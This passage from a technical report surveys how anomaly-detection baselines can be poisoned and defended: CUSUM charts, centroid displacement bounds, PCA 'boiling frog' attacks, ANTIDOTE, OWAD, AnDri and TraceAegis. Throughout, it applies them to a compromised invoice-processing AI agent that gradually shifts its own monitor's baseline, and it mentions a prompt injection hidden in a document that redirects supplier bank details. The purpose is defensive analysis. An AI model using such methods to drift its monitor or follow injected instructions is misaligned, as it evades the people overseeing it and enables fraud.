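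C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + z(t) − a)

where z is the usual score and a is an *allowance*, subtracted at every step so that chance variation does not build up. A matching total tracks decreases. The chart raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold h.

Suppose the invoice agent's average rises from 200 to 210 calls, half a standard deviation, and stays there. If the counts are normally distributed, a chart with limits at 3 standard deviations takes 155 days on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart with a = 0.25 and h = 8 gives false alarms about as rarely, once in 370 days, but by a standard approximation it detects the rise in about 29 days.

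This advantage depends on a fixed target. Helm and colleagues point out that if the target comes from a moving window, absorption affects the scores before the chart adds them up. Once the whole window lies after the shift, z behaves as it did before the shift, and the total stops growing. If the attacker also keeps the change small enough that each score exceeds its usual level by less than the allowance, the chart subtracts more than the attack adds. With a fixed target, the total keeps growing, but legitimate drift also makes it grow, so the false alarms of a fixed baseline return.

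Helm and colleagues still see some value in running a cumulative-sum chart beside an ordinary one, even if both have moving windows. A pattern of change that evades one chart may not evade the other, so the attacker has fewer patterns to choose from.

### How much data an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, quantify the effort needed to attack a *centroid detector*. This detector represents each record as a point in space, uses the average of n past points as its centre, and flags any new point more than a radius r from that centre. Each point it accepts helps determine the next centre. An attacker who can add points but not alter existing ones tries to move the centre until a chosen malicious point falls within the radius.

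They assumed that the attacker knows the detector and its current state. They measured progress as displacement D, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards the malicious point. With unlimited memory, the displacement after i attack points is at most ln(1 + i/n), so a displacement of D takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) points. With a finite window, D = i/n, so nD points are enough.

| Displacement | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, finite window |
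|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 1.7n | n |
| 3 radii | at least 19n | 3n |
| 5 radii | at least 147n | 5n |

Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially when memory is unlimited, because each new point counts for less as the memory fills. This also makes the detector slow to learn legitimate changes. With a finite window, new points never lose their influence. Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for choosing which old point to discard, and the attacker's effort grew only linearly under all of them. A window ten times as long requires ten times as many attack points.

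These figures apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. In a busy network, the attacker may supply only a fraction v. Placed as far ahead of the centre as the detector allows, each attack point adds 1/n to the displacement. Each honest point pulls the centre back towards its starting position, by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore changes at each step by

[v − (1 − v)D] / n

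which is zero when D = v/(1 − v).

The displacement approaches this limit but does not exceed it, however long the attack continues. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by only about 0.05 radii, and must supply half of the data to move it by one radius.

The protection such a limit gives depends on how far attacks lie outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 classes of attack from a security-testing toolkit. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary, so the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack (their text rounds this range to 5–20%). For one attack predicted to need 15.2%, a simulation failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. When the attacker supplied all the traffic,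 the attacks needed at most 35% as many points as the detector had started with.

The limit assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov dropped that assumption and added a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject too many honest points, it stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. In their tests, 0.5% was a workable threshold. With this safeguard, the limit for an attacker who supplies 5% of the data rises only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

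### When an agent supplies its own baseline

All of this protection comes from the honest share of the data. If v = 1, the term (1 − v)D disappears and the displacement grows by 1/n at every step, without limit. The same applies to a compromised agent with its own baseline, because every record in the window describes that agent's behaviour. This application to agents is an inference from the formula, as Kloft and Laskov studied web traffic from many senders and did not consider agents.

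It is also a worst case, because an attacker may control only some of the invoice agent's actions while the agent's ordinary work keeps pulling the baseline back. How much that work helps depends on what the monitor scores. If it scores single calls, the ordinary calls count as honest data. If it scores daily totals, an attacker who can add calls influences every record in the window.

A shared baseline restores part of the protection. If 500 agents contribute equally and one is compromised, v is 0.002, and the limit is about 0.002 radii. But the baseline must be wide enough to cover all 500 agents, so the compromised agent can misbehave more without any poisoning. The protection disappears if the same malicious document reaches every agent.

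The safeguard against excess false alarms has a similar problem. It tests the current baseline on honest data, which a fully compromised agent no longer produces. The company could keep old records of the agent for this test, but that amounts to adding a second, older reference window.

### What a second reference window adds

Several sources propose an older or independent reference. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, prescribes two windows. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the inputs to a language-model application with a "golden" reference from training data or a curated set. An attacker who arrives after deployment can't easily poison such a reference, but a new product launch could move the inputs away from it just as an attack would.

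Some theory supports combining references. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) works out exactly which changes escape detectors that compare two windows, assuming unlimited data. A change escapes two such detectors only if it escapes both, so adding a detector can shrink the set of missed changes but never enlarges it.

Under their assumption of unlimited data, a detector can find the slightest difference between two windows, so it detects steady growth, however slow. It misses changes that average out over a window. A detector that compares two adjacent one-week windows misses any pattern that repeats every week. One that compares a fixed reference with a moving one-week window also misses weekly patterns if their average matches the reference. So even a fixed baseline with unlimited data does not detect all drift. Slow change is hard to detect when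 data is limited, because noise hides small differences.

Hinder and colleagues also use this blind spot deliberately. In pressure readings from a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged the weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak it was meant to find. The invoice team could choose one-week windows for the same reason, but they would then miss malicious activity that repeats weekly.

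Suppose that the team adds a fixed baseline, with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, to its 90-day moving one. The two give different alarms:

| Change in the agent | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and lasting | Alarms that soon stop | Alarms until someone re-baselines |
| Slow and lasting | Few or no extra alarms | Alarms once the total change is large |

Adding a fixed baseline limits how far slow change can go without raising alarms. With a threshold of 2.5, if the typical day rises above 250 calls, at least half of all days will raise an alarm. The moving baseline alone sets no such limit. An alarm from only the fixed baseline also suggests that the change was slow, but it does not show what caused it.

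The drawback is that false alarms return. If the company's growth raises the typical daily count by 0.2 calls each day, that count passes 250 after 250 days, and frequent alarms follow until someone re-baselines. Chance alarms hardly increase, because in quiet periods the two baselines are nearly identical and flag the same days.

The team could tighten the cap by comparing the average of the last 30 days with the fixed baseline. An average varies less than a single day, so the smallest lasting shift the team could detect would fall from 50 calls to about 10. Legitimate growth also reaches a tighter cap sooner, so the check would flag the company's ordinary growth after about two months.

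A long second window that moves avoids some of these alarms but removes the cap. The absorption lemma applies to a window of any finite length, so a year-long window only makes the attack take longer. The delay may still be useful because it gives other checks more time to find the attack.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that help schedule machine maintenance, for example, limits how far each new prediction about a machine's condition may fall below those it has already accepted. An idealised attacker who planned afresh for every window still dragged the predictions down far enough to cause a false alarm in 64% of the healthy windows tested. With a fixed range of permitted values, the attacker succeeded in all of them. The limit also made the decline gradual, which left a steady, visible trace in the history. The paper suggests measuring change from the last state that a person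 verified, instead of from predictions the monitor accepted by itself.

For the invoice agent, that would mean a baseline that stays fixed until an approver decides to update it. The cap on slow change then applies between one approval and the next. If an attacker has slowly raised the typical day to 250 calls and the approver accepts this as growth, the new baseline permits 300. Keeping copies of earlier approved baselines would let the company undo the mistake, but restoring one would also discard every legitimate change learned since. The same problem arises with agents' memories, where Baek and colleagues list as an open question how to roll back what an attacker has corrupted without losing what the agent has usefully learned.

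## Experiments in which an attacker shifts the baseline

The bounds on displacement apply to idealised detectors. To find out how much data an attacker must add to shift the baseline of a more realistic one, researchers have tried poisoning detectors trained on internet traffic, industrial sensor readings and software files. Poisoning worked well in the earliest experiments. Later results are more mixed and seem to depend largely on which data each detector learned from.

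### One week of poisoned traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, attacked a detector of unusual traffic on an internet backbone, the long-distance links between regional hubs. The figures here come from a fuller account in Nelson (2010), *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

The traffic came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. Every five minutes the network recorded the volume on its links, which gave 54 numbers. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which such numbers vary most. Four directions captured most of the variation, because a few large flows dominated the traffic. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal and scores only what is left over:

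score = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖²

Here x is the list of 54 measurements, c is its average over the training week, I is the identity matrix and V holds the four directions. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. The detector learned a new baseline every week because ordinary traffic changes gradually.

The attacker planned a denial-of-service attack that would overwhelm a victim with a flood of traffic, and wanted the flood to cross the backbone unnoticed. During the training week, the attacker sent extra traffic along the route the flood would later take. This increased the variation along that route, so the directions in V turned towards it and the detector later treated much of the flood as normal variation.

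Nelson trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next, choosing these weeks because the detector performed best on them. The test simulated a flood in every five-minute interval on each of 144 flows, one for each pairing of an entry hub with an exit hub, for a total of about 290,000 floods. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of them. It missed 28% when an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry added enough traffic to raise the average load on the affected links by 10%. It missed 38% when the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nelson considers such knowledge unattainable and included the case to find the limits of the method.

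Moving the alarm threshold did not fix the detector. With 20% extra traffic, its average trade-off between detections and false alarms was close to that of random guessing.

Nelson calculated the false-alarm rates in this trade-off only from moments when traffic stayed near a smoothed trend, because he could not be sure that the Abilene records were free of real anomalies. For each flow, this excluded the 1% of moments that strayed furthest from the trend. Sudden legitimate changes would be among them, so the experiment measures how poisoning hides an attack but provides little evidence about telling an attack from legitimate change.

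### Trading time for volume

A more patient attacker could spread the poisoning over several weeks. Nelson calls this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice slowly heating water. Each week in this test, the detector discarded the intervals it had flagged and learned a new baseline from the rest of that week's traffic.

When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the share of missed floods rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. At 15% a week, it passed 70% in the same time. At 2% a week, it also passed 50%, but this took up to ten weeks.

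Nelson compares the 5% schedule with the single-week attack, which needed an immediate increase of about 18% to hide half of the floods. This comparison overstates the difference in added traffic, because growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, almost as much as in the single-week attack. Nelson elsewhere applies the growth rate to the added traffic alone, which would give a different total. The gradual attack's advantage is that no single week looks very different from the week before.

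The screening did little to stop the poisoning. Under the three slower schedules, the detector discarded about 5% of the added traffic. Under the fastest, it discarded much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month. By then the detector had learned from the poisoned traffic it had let through, and it was screening new traffic against that corrupted baseline.

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) used the same folk tale in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, work first presented in 2009. The paper studies network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position on an imaginary map so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the computers. It presents the attack as a limitation of using anomaly detection to secure these systems. The computers keep revising their positions from one another's reports, so a defender has no separate training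 period to guard.

### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to mislead because variance squares each deviation, which gives a few extreme values a great deal of weight. The invoice agent's monitor had the same weakness when four days of 260 calls raised its standard deviation. ANTIDOTE, the detector that Rubinstein and colleagues built as a defence, looks for directions that maximise the *median absolute deviation* instead:

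MAD = median(|xᵢ − median(x)|)

An extreme value shifts this median no more than a moderately high one does. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, which allows for more large residuals than a normal distribution would predict.

If the invoice agent's counts follow a normal curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Using the median and rescaled MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation raises the score on the fifth day of 260 calls from 2.44 to about 2.8, and the alarms last about nine days instead of four. That gives the security team another working week, but the monitor still comes to treat 260 calls a day as normal.

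An attacker who controls less than half of the data cannot move the MAD arbitrarily far, and no measure of spread can withstand a larger share. This is strong protection on a backbone, where most traffic is legitimate. It is much weaker against a compromised agent that has its own baseline, because the agent could supply half of a 90-day window in 45 days.

On the Abilene traffic, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the PCA detector at any given level of poisoning. It was slightly worse than PCA on unpoisoned data, but better with only 5% extra traffic. When the poisoning was slow, with growth of 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. Under the faster schedules, the share of missed floods peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE detected more and more of the added traffic and excluded it from the next baseline.

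One reason to be cautious about this success is that the attacks were designed to target PCA. The fully informed attack was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, which suggests that an attacker who targeted ANTIDOTE would do better. Nelson left open what the worst-case attack would be, though he thought it unlikely that any attack would defeat the detector completely.

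The other reason concerns legitimate change. Nelson ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic with no lasting drift. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often did badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. He argues that steady traffic gives the detector its best chance, so an attack that works there should also work in practice. That argument is fair for the attack but not for the defence, because ANTIDOTE never had to reject poisoned traffic in those tests while accepting a real change in how people used the network. This matters because a method that discounts outliers will also discount the first days of a legitimate change.

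### Industrial sensors and two conflicting papers

The monitors on industrial control systems, which run plants such as waterworks, also need retraining as equipment and conditions change. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could exploit this retraining. The detector was an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct ordinary readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong.

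The attacker in the study has taken over one or more sensors and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The attacker might aim to report a low water level when a tank is full, so that the tank overflows. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings, so the attacker can't send harmless readings to one and malicious readings to the other. New readings join the training data only if they raised no alarm. The poisoning must also not cause false alarms on ordinary data, since a burst of them would make staff suspicious.

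On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, poisoning failed to hide any of the ten attacks relevant to the test. In the wider experiments, it worked for only a few types and sizes of attack. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that neural-network detectors for physical systems are harder to poison than classifiers of malware or images.

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reached a conclusion that sounded quite different from their earlier one. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, they claimed the first demonstration of poisoning against such detectors and reported that it was effective on both synthetic and real industrial data.

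Differences in method do not readily explain the disagreement. Both papers attack autoencoders, assume a fully informed attacker who controls sensors, use the same two families of poisoning algorithm and exclude from retraining any data that raised an alarm. But the claims may conflict less than they seem to. In the 2020 experiments on SWaT, poisoning succeeded for none of a fixed set of attacks. The 2021 claim is that poisoning can work on real data, which does not require it to work for every attack. Both can be true if poisoning hides some attacks and not others, as the 2020 results showed overall. Since the papers share two authors and most of their method, they are better read as one line of work with a changed emphasis than as two independent results.

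Even so, these detectors seem harder to poison than the PCA detector, and two features of the set-up probably contributed. Physical laws link a plant's readings, so a false water level may conflict with readings from pumps and valves that the attacker does not control. The detector also added new readings to its old training data, whereas the PCA detector discarded everything older than a week. Kloft and Laskov's analysis of centroid detectors found that keeping data for longer makes poisoning much harder. Neither feature guarantees safety, because the 2021 attacks succeeded against a detector that also kept its old data.

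Never retraining the detector was an unattractive alternative. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where behaviour had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

### A classifier with a drift detector beside it

Some defenders use both a classifier, which decides whether a file is malware, and a drift detector, which flags files that look unlike the training data for analysts to check. An attacker then has to get past both. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot found some resistance to poisoning in drift detectors that, unlike Korycki and Krawczyk's, were not designed to resist it.

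The experiments used one collection of Windows programs and one of Android apps. The classifier and drift detector were first trained on files dated up to late 2019, then tested on files from a later month. In most tests, analysts inspected the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual and blocked any malware among them. For the Windows collection, that meant checking about 8% of the month's 6,212 files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector ranked it outside the top 500.

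The attacker knew a random 10% of the original training files and could submit altered but harmless programs to the public collections from which the defender drew new training data. Analysts labelled every new file correctly, but the models could still learn to associate some feature of the altered files with harmlessness, and so miss malware with the same feature.

Submitting more of these files could make the attack less successful. Yang and colleagues observed this on both collections with CADE, a drift detector built on an autoencoder, and found similar effects with a second detector, Transcendent. They argue that the autoencoder has to reconstruct each altered file accurately but does not have enough room near the centre of the harmless group to keep many such files apart. It therefore places them further out, where malware with the same feature looks unusual and goes on the analysts'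 list.

The drift detector also changed the results when the attacker altered only the malware, not the training data. Against the classifier alone, larger alterations worked better, and success on the Windows files rose from about 78% to 100%. With CADE added, making already large alterations larger could reduce success. Transcendent was less consistent because it measures distance from a boundary between malware and harmless files, so a file far from all the others can look typical if it lies deep on the harmless side.

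This result comes from a particular design and may not hold for every pair of models. To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang and colleagues added only the attacker's files when they retrained, whereas real retraining would mix them with many ordinary ones. Both models also used properties of files that had never been run, so the results apply to behavioural baselines only by analogy.

### What decided the outcome

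The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct ranking, but the table shows how much the training rules varied.

| Experiment | Data the detector learned from | What the attacker added | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson, PCA, one week | The previous week | 10% more traffic on the affected links | 28%, up from 3.67% |
| Nelson, PCA, three weeks | The previous week, without flagged intervals | Traffic growing by 5% a week | 50%, up from 3.67% |
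| Nelson, ANTIDOTE, ten weeks | The previous week, without flagged intervals | Traffic growing by 2% a week | Under 20% |
| Kravchik and Shabtai, SWaT | Old data, plus new data that raised no alarm | False readings from captured sensors | None of ten |
| Yang and colleagues, CADE | Original files, plus unusual new ones with correct labels | Altered harmless files | Fewer, in some tests, as the attacker added more |

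The attacker's share of the data matters, but no single figure separates safe from unsafe. An attacker who increased traffic by 10% supplied about 9% of what the affected links carried. Against Kloft and Laskov's web detector, the attacker needed a share of between 5.5% and 15.2%. A spam filter was far more fragile. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports that when attack messages made up 1% of its training mail, the filter wrongly flagged 40% of legitimate messages. That attack aimed to cause false alarms, which can be just as useful to an attacker as evading detection if the owner responds by switching the filter off.

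These shares differ partly because learning methods weight records differently. The share can also grow without further effort by the attacker when the monitored systems learn from one another, as Helm and colleagues' simulated agents did.

The effect of retraining more or less often is harder to isolate. Nelson always retrained weekly, though he notes that the attack does not depend on that interval. If the attack needs a fixed number of retrainings, the one that took three weeks would take about three months against a detector retrained monthly. Legitimate changes would also keep raising alarms for up to a month before the baseline caught up. How much old data the detector keeps may matter as much as how often it retrains.

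Excluding data that had raised an alarm from training protected detectors less than one might expect. Nelson's PCA detector and the industrial detectors both did this, but the PCA detector failed within weeks, while the industrial detectors, tested on SWaT, resisted attack. This kind of screening is only as good as the current baseline, which determines what raises an alarm. ANTIDOTE followed the same rule with more success because its baseline moved less. Yang and colleagues' defender did almost the opposite, choosing the most unusual files for training and relying on analysts to label them correctly.

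Correct labels do not solve the problem either, because much of the poisoned data is harmless in itself. Nelson's attacker sent surplus traffic that did no damage before the flood. Yang and colleagues' attacker submitted working, harmless programs. The invoice agent's attacker could likewise add a few extra lookups of supplier records each day. An approver who reviewed those calls one by one would find nothing to object to, and would instead have to ask why the total was rising.

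### From the cost of an attack to its frequency

These experiments measure how much effort poisoning takes once an attacker has decided to try it. For use in risk analysis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned records an attacker should expect to need against three common methods. It checks these estimates against the number needed to hide real anomalies in standard test data. A company could use the estimates to choose between detectors or to decide how long a reference window should be.

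The experiments cannot show how often attackers try to poison deployed monitors, which a full risk assessment would also have to include. The researchers chose the targets and the start of the attacks, and they often gave the attacker more knowledge than an outsider would have. The attacks' success rates therefore do not indicate what share of the drift in a company's own monitor is malicious.

The company's alarm log is not much help, because successful poisoning is designed to raise few alarms. Comparing current behaviour with an older baseline could reveal slow poisoning, but would not distinguish it from legitimate drift.

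## Experiments on separating attack from change

Several research groups have tried to make the cause of a deviation easier to find by giving the monitor information that a deviation score does not contain, such as an analyst's labels or the text of the task a user set. How much this helps depends largely on where the information came from and whether an attacker could have supplied it.

### OWAD: labels for a few well-chosen records

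Han, Wang and colleagues built OWAD (*Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, 2023) for neural-network detectors that learn only from normal data. Such a detector registers both legitimate changes and attacks as departures from normal. In a talk on the work, Han and colleagues said a key insight was that nobody can distinguish the two without labels. OWAD therefore relies on an analyst for labels, and is designed to need as few as possible. It works alongside an existing detector in four steps.

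OWAD first calibrates the detector's outputs, which can cluster in a narrow band such as 0.9 to 1.0. It replaces each output with the share of known normal records whose output is no higher. For example, if four normal records have outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, these become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Calibration keeps the outputs in the same order and lets OWAD compare them over time.

Next, OWAD tests whether the distribution of calibrated outputs has shifted. It sorts old and new outputs into bins and measures how much the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

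D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log[P(b) / Q(b)]

Here P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of the two sets that fall into bin b. To test whether chance could explain the difference, OWAD repeatedly shuffles the records between the sets and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large, it reports a shift. When Han and colleagues ran the test on raw outputs instead of calibrated ones, it missed a shift in both their network data and their log data.

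A reported shift means only that the distribution has changed. The new records may include attacks, so the third step selects the records that an analyst should examine. OWAD gives every old and new record a weight between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights to minimise

reconstruction error + λ₁ × labelling cost + λ₂ × indecision

The reconstruction error is small if the selected records together reproduce the new distribution. The labelling term rises when OWAD discards old records, which analysts have already checked, or selects new ones, which they have not. The last term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so that each record is clearly selected or not. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms, and a team short of analysts can raise λ₁.

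OWAD also selects any new record whose output falls outside the range of the old outputs. An analyst would therefore probably see the invoice agent's first edit of bank details on both Mondays.

The analyst removes any anomalies from the selection, and OWAD updates the detector with what is left. To keep the detector from forgetting what is still valid, OWAD adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

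new loss = usual loss + λ₃ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

θᵢ is a network parameter before the update, θᵢ* is its value afterwards, and Ωᵢ measures how much the parameter matters for old behaviour. Old records that do not represent the new distribution contribute less to Ωᵢ, so the update can overwrite outdated knowledge more easily than knowledge that still applies.

OWAD learns only from records that somebody has checked, which is safer than learning from everything the detector has not flagged. But poisoned records that are harmless in themselves, like those of Nelson's attacker, would still pass the check.

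### How many labels, and what they buy

Han and colleagues tested OWAD with three detectors. The first, which looks for network intrusions, ran on ten years of traffic from decoy machines in and around Kyoto University's network. The second, which looks for anomalies in system logs, ran on logs from 214 days of a supercomputer's operation. The third, which looks for attackers moving from computer to computer inside an organisation, ran on 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

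Labelling 10% of the new network records, 30% of the logs and 5% of the logins was enough. For the network, this meant labelling 5,000 records once a year. Labelling 30% of the logs took relatively little work, because many were identical and the first update needed fewer than a thousand labels.

The most detailed comparison with other methods uses the log data. Han and colleagues used each method to update the detector once, with the same number of labels, and then tested the updated detector at several later points. The F-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

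| Method | False alarms, first test | Missed anomalies, first test | F-score, first test | F-score, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| UNLEARN, which corrects individual errors | 3,350 | 105 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Transcendent | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

OWAD and Transcendent, the drift detector that Yang and colleagues also used, left almost the same number of false alarms, so a team that counted only false alarms would have rated the two methods as equal. But Transcendent missed four times as many anomalies as the detector without updates, while OWAD missed slightly fewer than that detector.

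OWAD's lead was smaller on the other data, where Han and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random anomaly scores as more suspicious than a random normal record. At the third test, OWAD's AUC was 0.75 on network traffic and 0.81 on logins, against 0.74 and 0.79 for the best rival. Some rivals overtook OWAD when analysts labelled nearly every record. With few labels, several rivals did worse than no update. OWAD's main advantage is thus that it makes better use of scarce labels.

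Early updates also worked better than late ones. On the third log test, OWAD scored about 0.65 if it had updated the detector at the first opportunity, but less than 0.45 if it had waited for the second. Han and colleagues think this is because the shift had grown by then and was harder to recover from. If so, a company that takes too long to approve a legitimate change gets a less accurate detector as well as extra alarms.

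One user in the login data logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. An approver would find this change hard to judge, because Han and colleagues describe the logins as authorised, but an intruder's movements can also look like a sudden spread across the network. If a team had permanently re-baselined in the third week, the monitor would have gone on accepting 362 destinations after the user had returned to about 42. A time-boxed exception would have suited this change better.

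### A trial on power-grid logs

Public datasets rarely record why behaviour changed. To study causes, Han and colleagues worked with a large Chinese grid company to collect 18 weeks of logs from over 20 devices in its control system, starting in October 2021. They reported results for three representative devices. Analysts checked the alarms to find the false ones.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
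|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The test reported shifts on devices B and C, both with legitimate causes. On device B, the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service had changed gradually. Device C's services started in a different order after a system update around week 9. For one device, OWAD picked out about 200 logs, and an operator needed about half an hour to label and explain them.

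The OWAD trial provides some of the best data available on legitimate change in a working system, and the drop in false alarms is large. The trial can't show whether OWAD still detected attacks after the update, because the company had no confirmed attacks to test it on. A detector that accepted everything would have raised no false alarms at all. Transcendent's result on the supercomputer logs is a reason to take seriously the possibility that OWAD could miss attacks after the update.

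In the trial, the selected logs pointed to the right place, but the explanation for device C came from knowing about the system update. A change record could have supplied that knowledge directly and shown the team when to check for shifts. Han and colleagues recommend checking after events such as updates, as well as at regular intervals.

### Patterns that come and go

In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) tried to distinguish anomalies from legitimate change without an analyst. Their method, AnDri, uses the timing of behaviour. For example, heavy rain may be rare over a whole year but common every August, and a detector that uses only overall frequency will flag it as an anomaly each August.

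AnDri keeps a library of normal patterns, each of which is a short stretch of typical data. For each pattern, it measures how well a new stretch matches:

m = 1 if d ≤ τ, and m = exp[−η(d − τ)] otherwise

Here d is the distance between the stretch and the pattern, τ is the largest distance that counts as a full match, and η sets how quickly the match weakens beyond τ. A pattern is *active* if its average match over a recent window is high enough. AnDri scores new data by their distance from the nearest active pattern. It keeps inactive patterns in memory, so it does not have to relearn a pattern that returns each August.

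The invoice agent might have one pattern for ordinary days and another for the month-end rush. A single baseline would have to be wide enough for both. With AnDri, a month-end workload on the 10th would at first raise an alarm.

If no known pattern is active, AnDri looks for a group of similar stretches in the recent data. If it finds a large enough group, it adds a new normal pattern, and otherwise it treats the data as anomalous. This is reasonable for rainfall, which nobody is manipulating, but an attacker could get malicious behaviour accepted by repeating it often enough. Park and colleagues acknowledge that recurring anomalies can resemble a new normal pattern, and they designed the activation rule to keep out patterns that appear only occasionally. But the rule takes its timing information from the monitored data, so it offers little protection against someone who controls those data.

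The tests of AnDri examined transitions from one normal pattern to another, when older methods often raise false alarms. On four datasets covering rainfall, road traffic, computer servers and air temperature, AnDri found about as many anomalies during transitions as SAND, an earlier adaptive method, and its false-alarm rate was 76% lower on average. The labels may have helped AnDri. In the road-traffic data, for instance, they already allowed for weekends, seasons and holidays, the kind of context AnDri was built to use.

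Some false alarms remain because a new pattern takes time to become active, and its first stretches still get high anomaly scores. AnDri can wait for more data before reporting an anomaly. This delay does little harm with old weather records, but a payment to a changed bank account could go out before the monitor reports it.

### Relearning on a schedule or after a trigger

OWAD and AnDri relearn only when something suggests that the old baseline no longer fits. SAND instead relearns with each batch of data, whether or not anything has changed. AnDri ran 1.5 to 7 times faster than SAND, partly because it regroups the data only when its active patterns stop fitting.

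Han and colleagues found a similar reduction in labels in an experiment that updated the log and login detectors at ten successive points. Scheduled retraining used labels for every new record, whereas OWAD used labels only for the records it selected. Retraining did slightly better at some points in the login data, but it needed dozens of times as many labels.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the trigger, because the methods also differ in their training data and in how they learn from it. OWAD's checks also ran on a schedule, once a year for the network data and every nine weeks for the power grid. On device A, false alarms rose from 14 to 79 without the test detecting a shift, so a team that relies on a trigger can also end up with more false alarms and no update.

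An attacker can prepare for relearning that runs on a schedule, and can set off relearning that runs on a trigger by causing a large enough change in behaviour. OWAD still requires an analyst to label the selected records before the detector learns from them, but AnDri has no such check.

### Rules learned from an agent's past runs

Monitors for AI agents can use more than counts and times, because much of what an agent does passes through its tools as readable text. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) recorded which tools an agent called, in what order, and each tool's inputs and outputs. The system needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

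TraceAegis works out the usual order of tool calls from past runs that it assumes are normal, and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For a test agent that directs patients to clinics, for example, the system might learn that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. It flags a new run if the order of calls is unfamiliar. If the order is familiar, it checks the conditions, and would flag a run that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

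Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences caused by malicious instructions or invalid tasks, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached an F-score of 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. When the same model judged the runs without learned rules, it scored 0.85 and 0.84.

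The reported precision and accuracy imply that about half of the clinic runs in the test were abnormal, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about ten of 300 benign ones. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 36 would be genuine at the same error rates.

The results also depended on the language model. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 130 of the 150 purchasing runs that had steps in a familiar order but the wrong content. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, it caught 64.

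The test leaves out legitimate new workflows. Every unfamiliar sequence among the abnormal runs was malicious or invalid, so a system could do well by treating every new sequence as bad. The invoice agent's new feature and the attack would both fail the first check.

Once the finance team had approved the feature and added its runs to the history, TraceAegis might learn the useful rule that the agent edits a supplier's bank details when that supplier's invoice carries new ones. The hidden line in the document contained an instruction to change the details of a whole list of suppliers, so following it would break this rule, but a forged invoice that appeared to come from one supplier would satisfy it.

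The history also needs protection from malicious runs, because TraceAegis assumes that new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones. Later normal runs will therefore not remove what the system learned from a malicious run.

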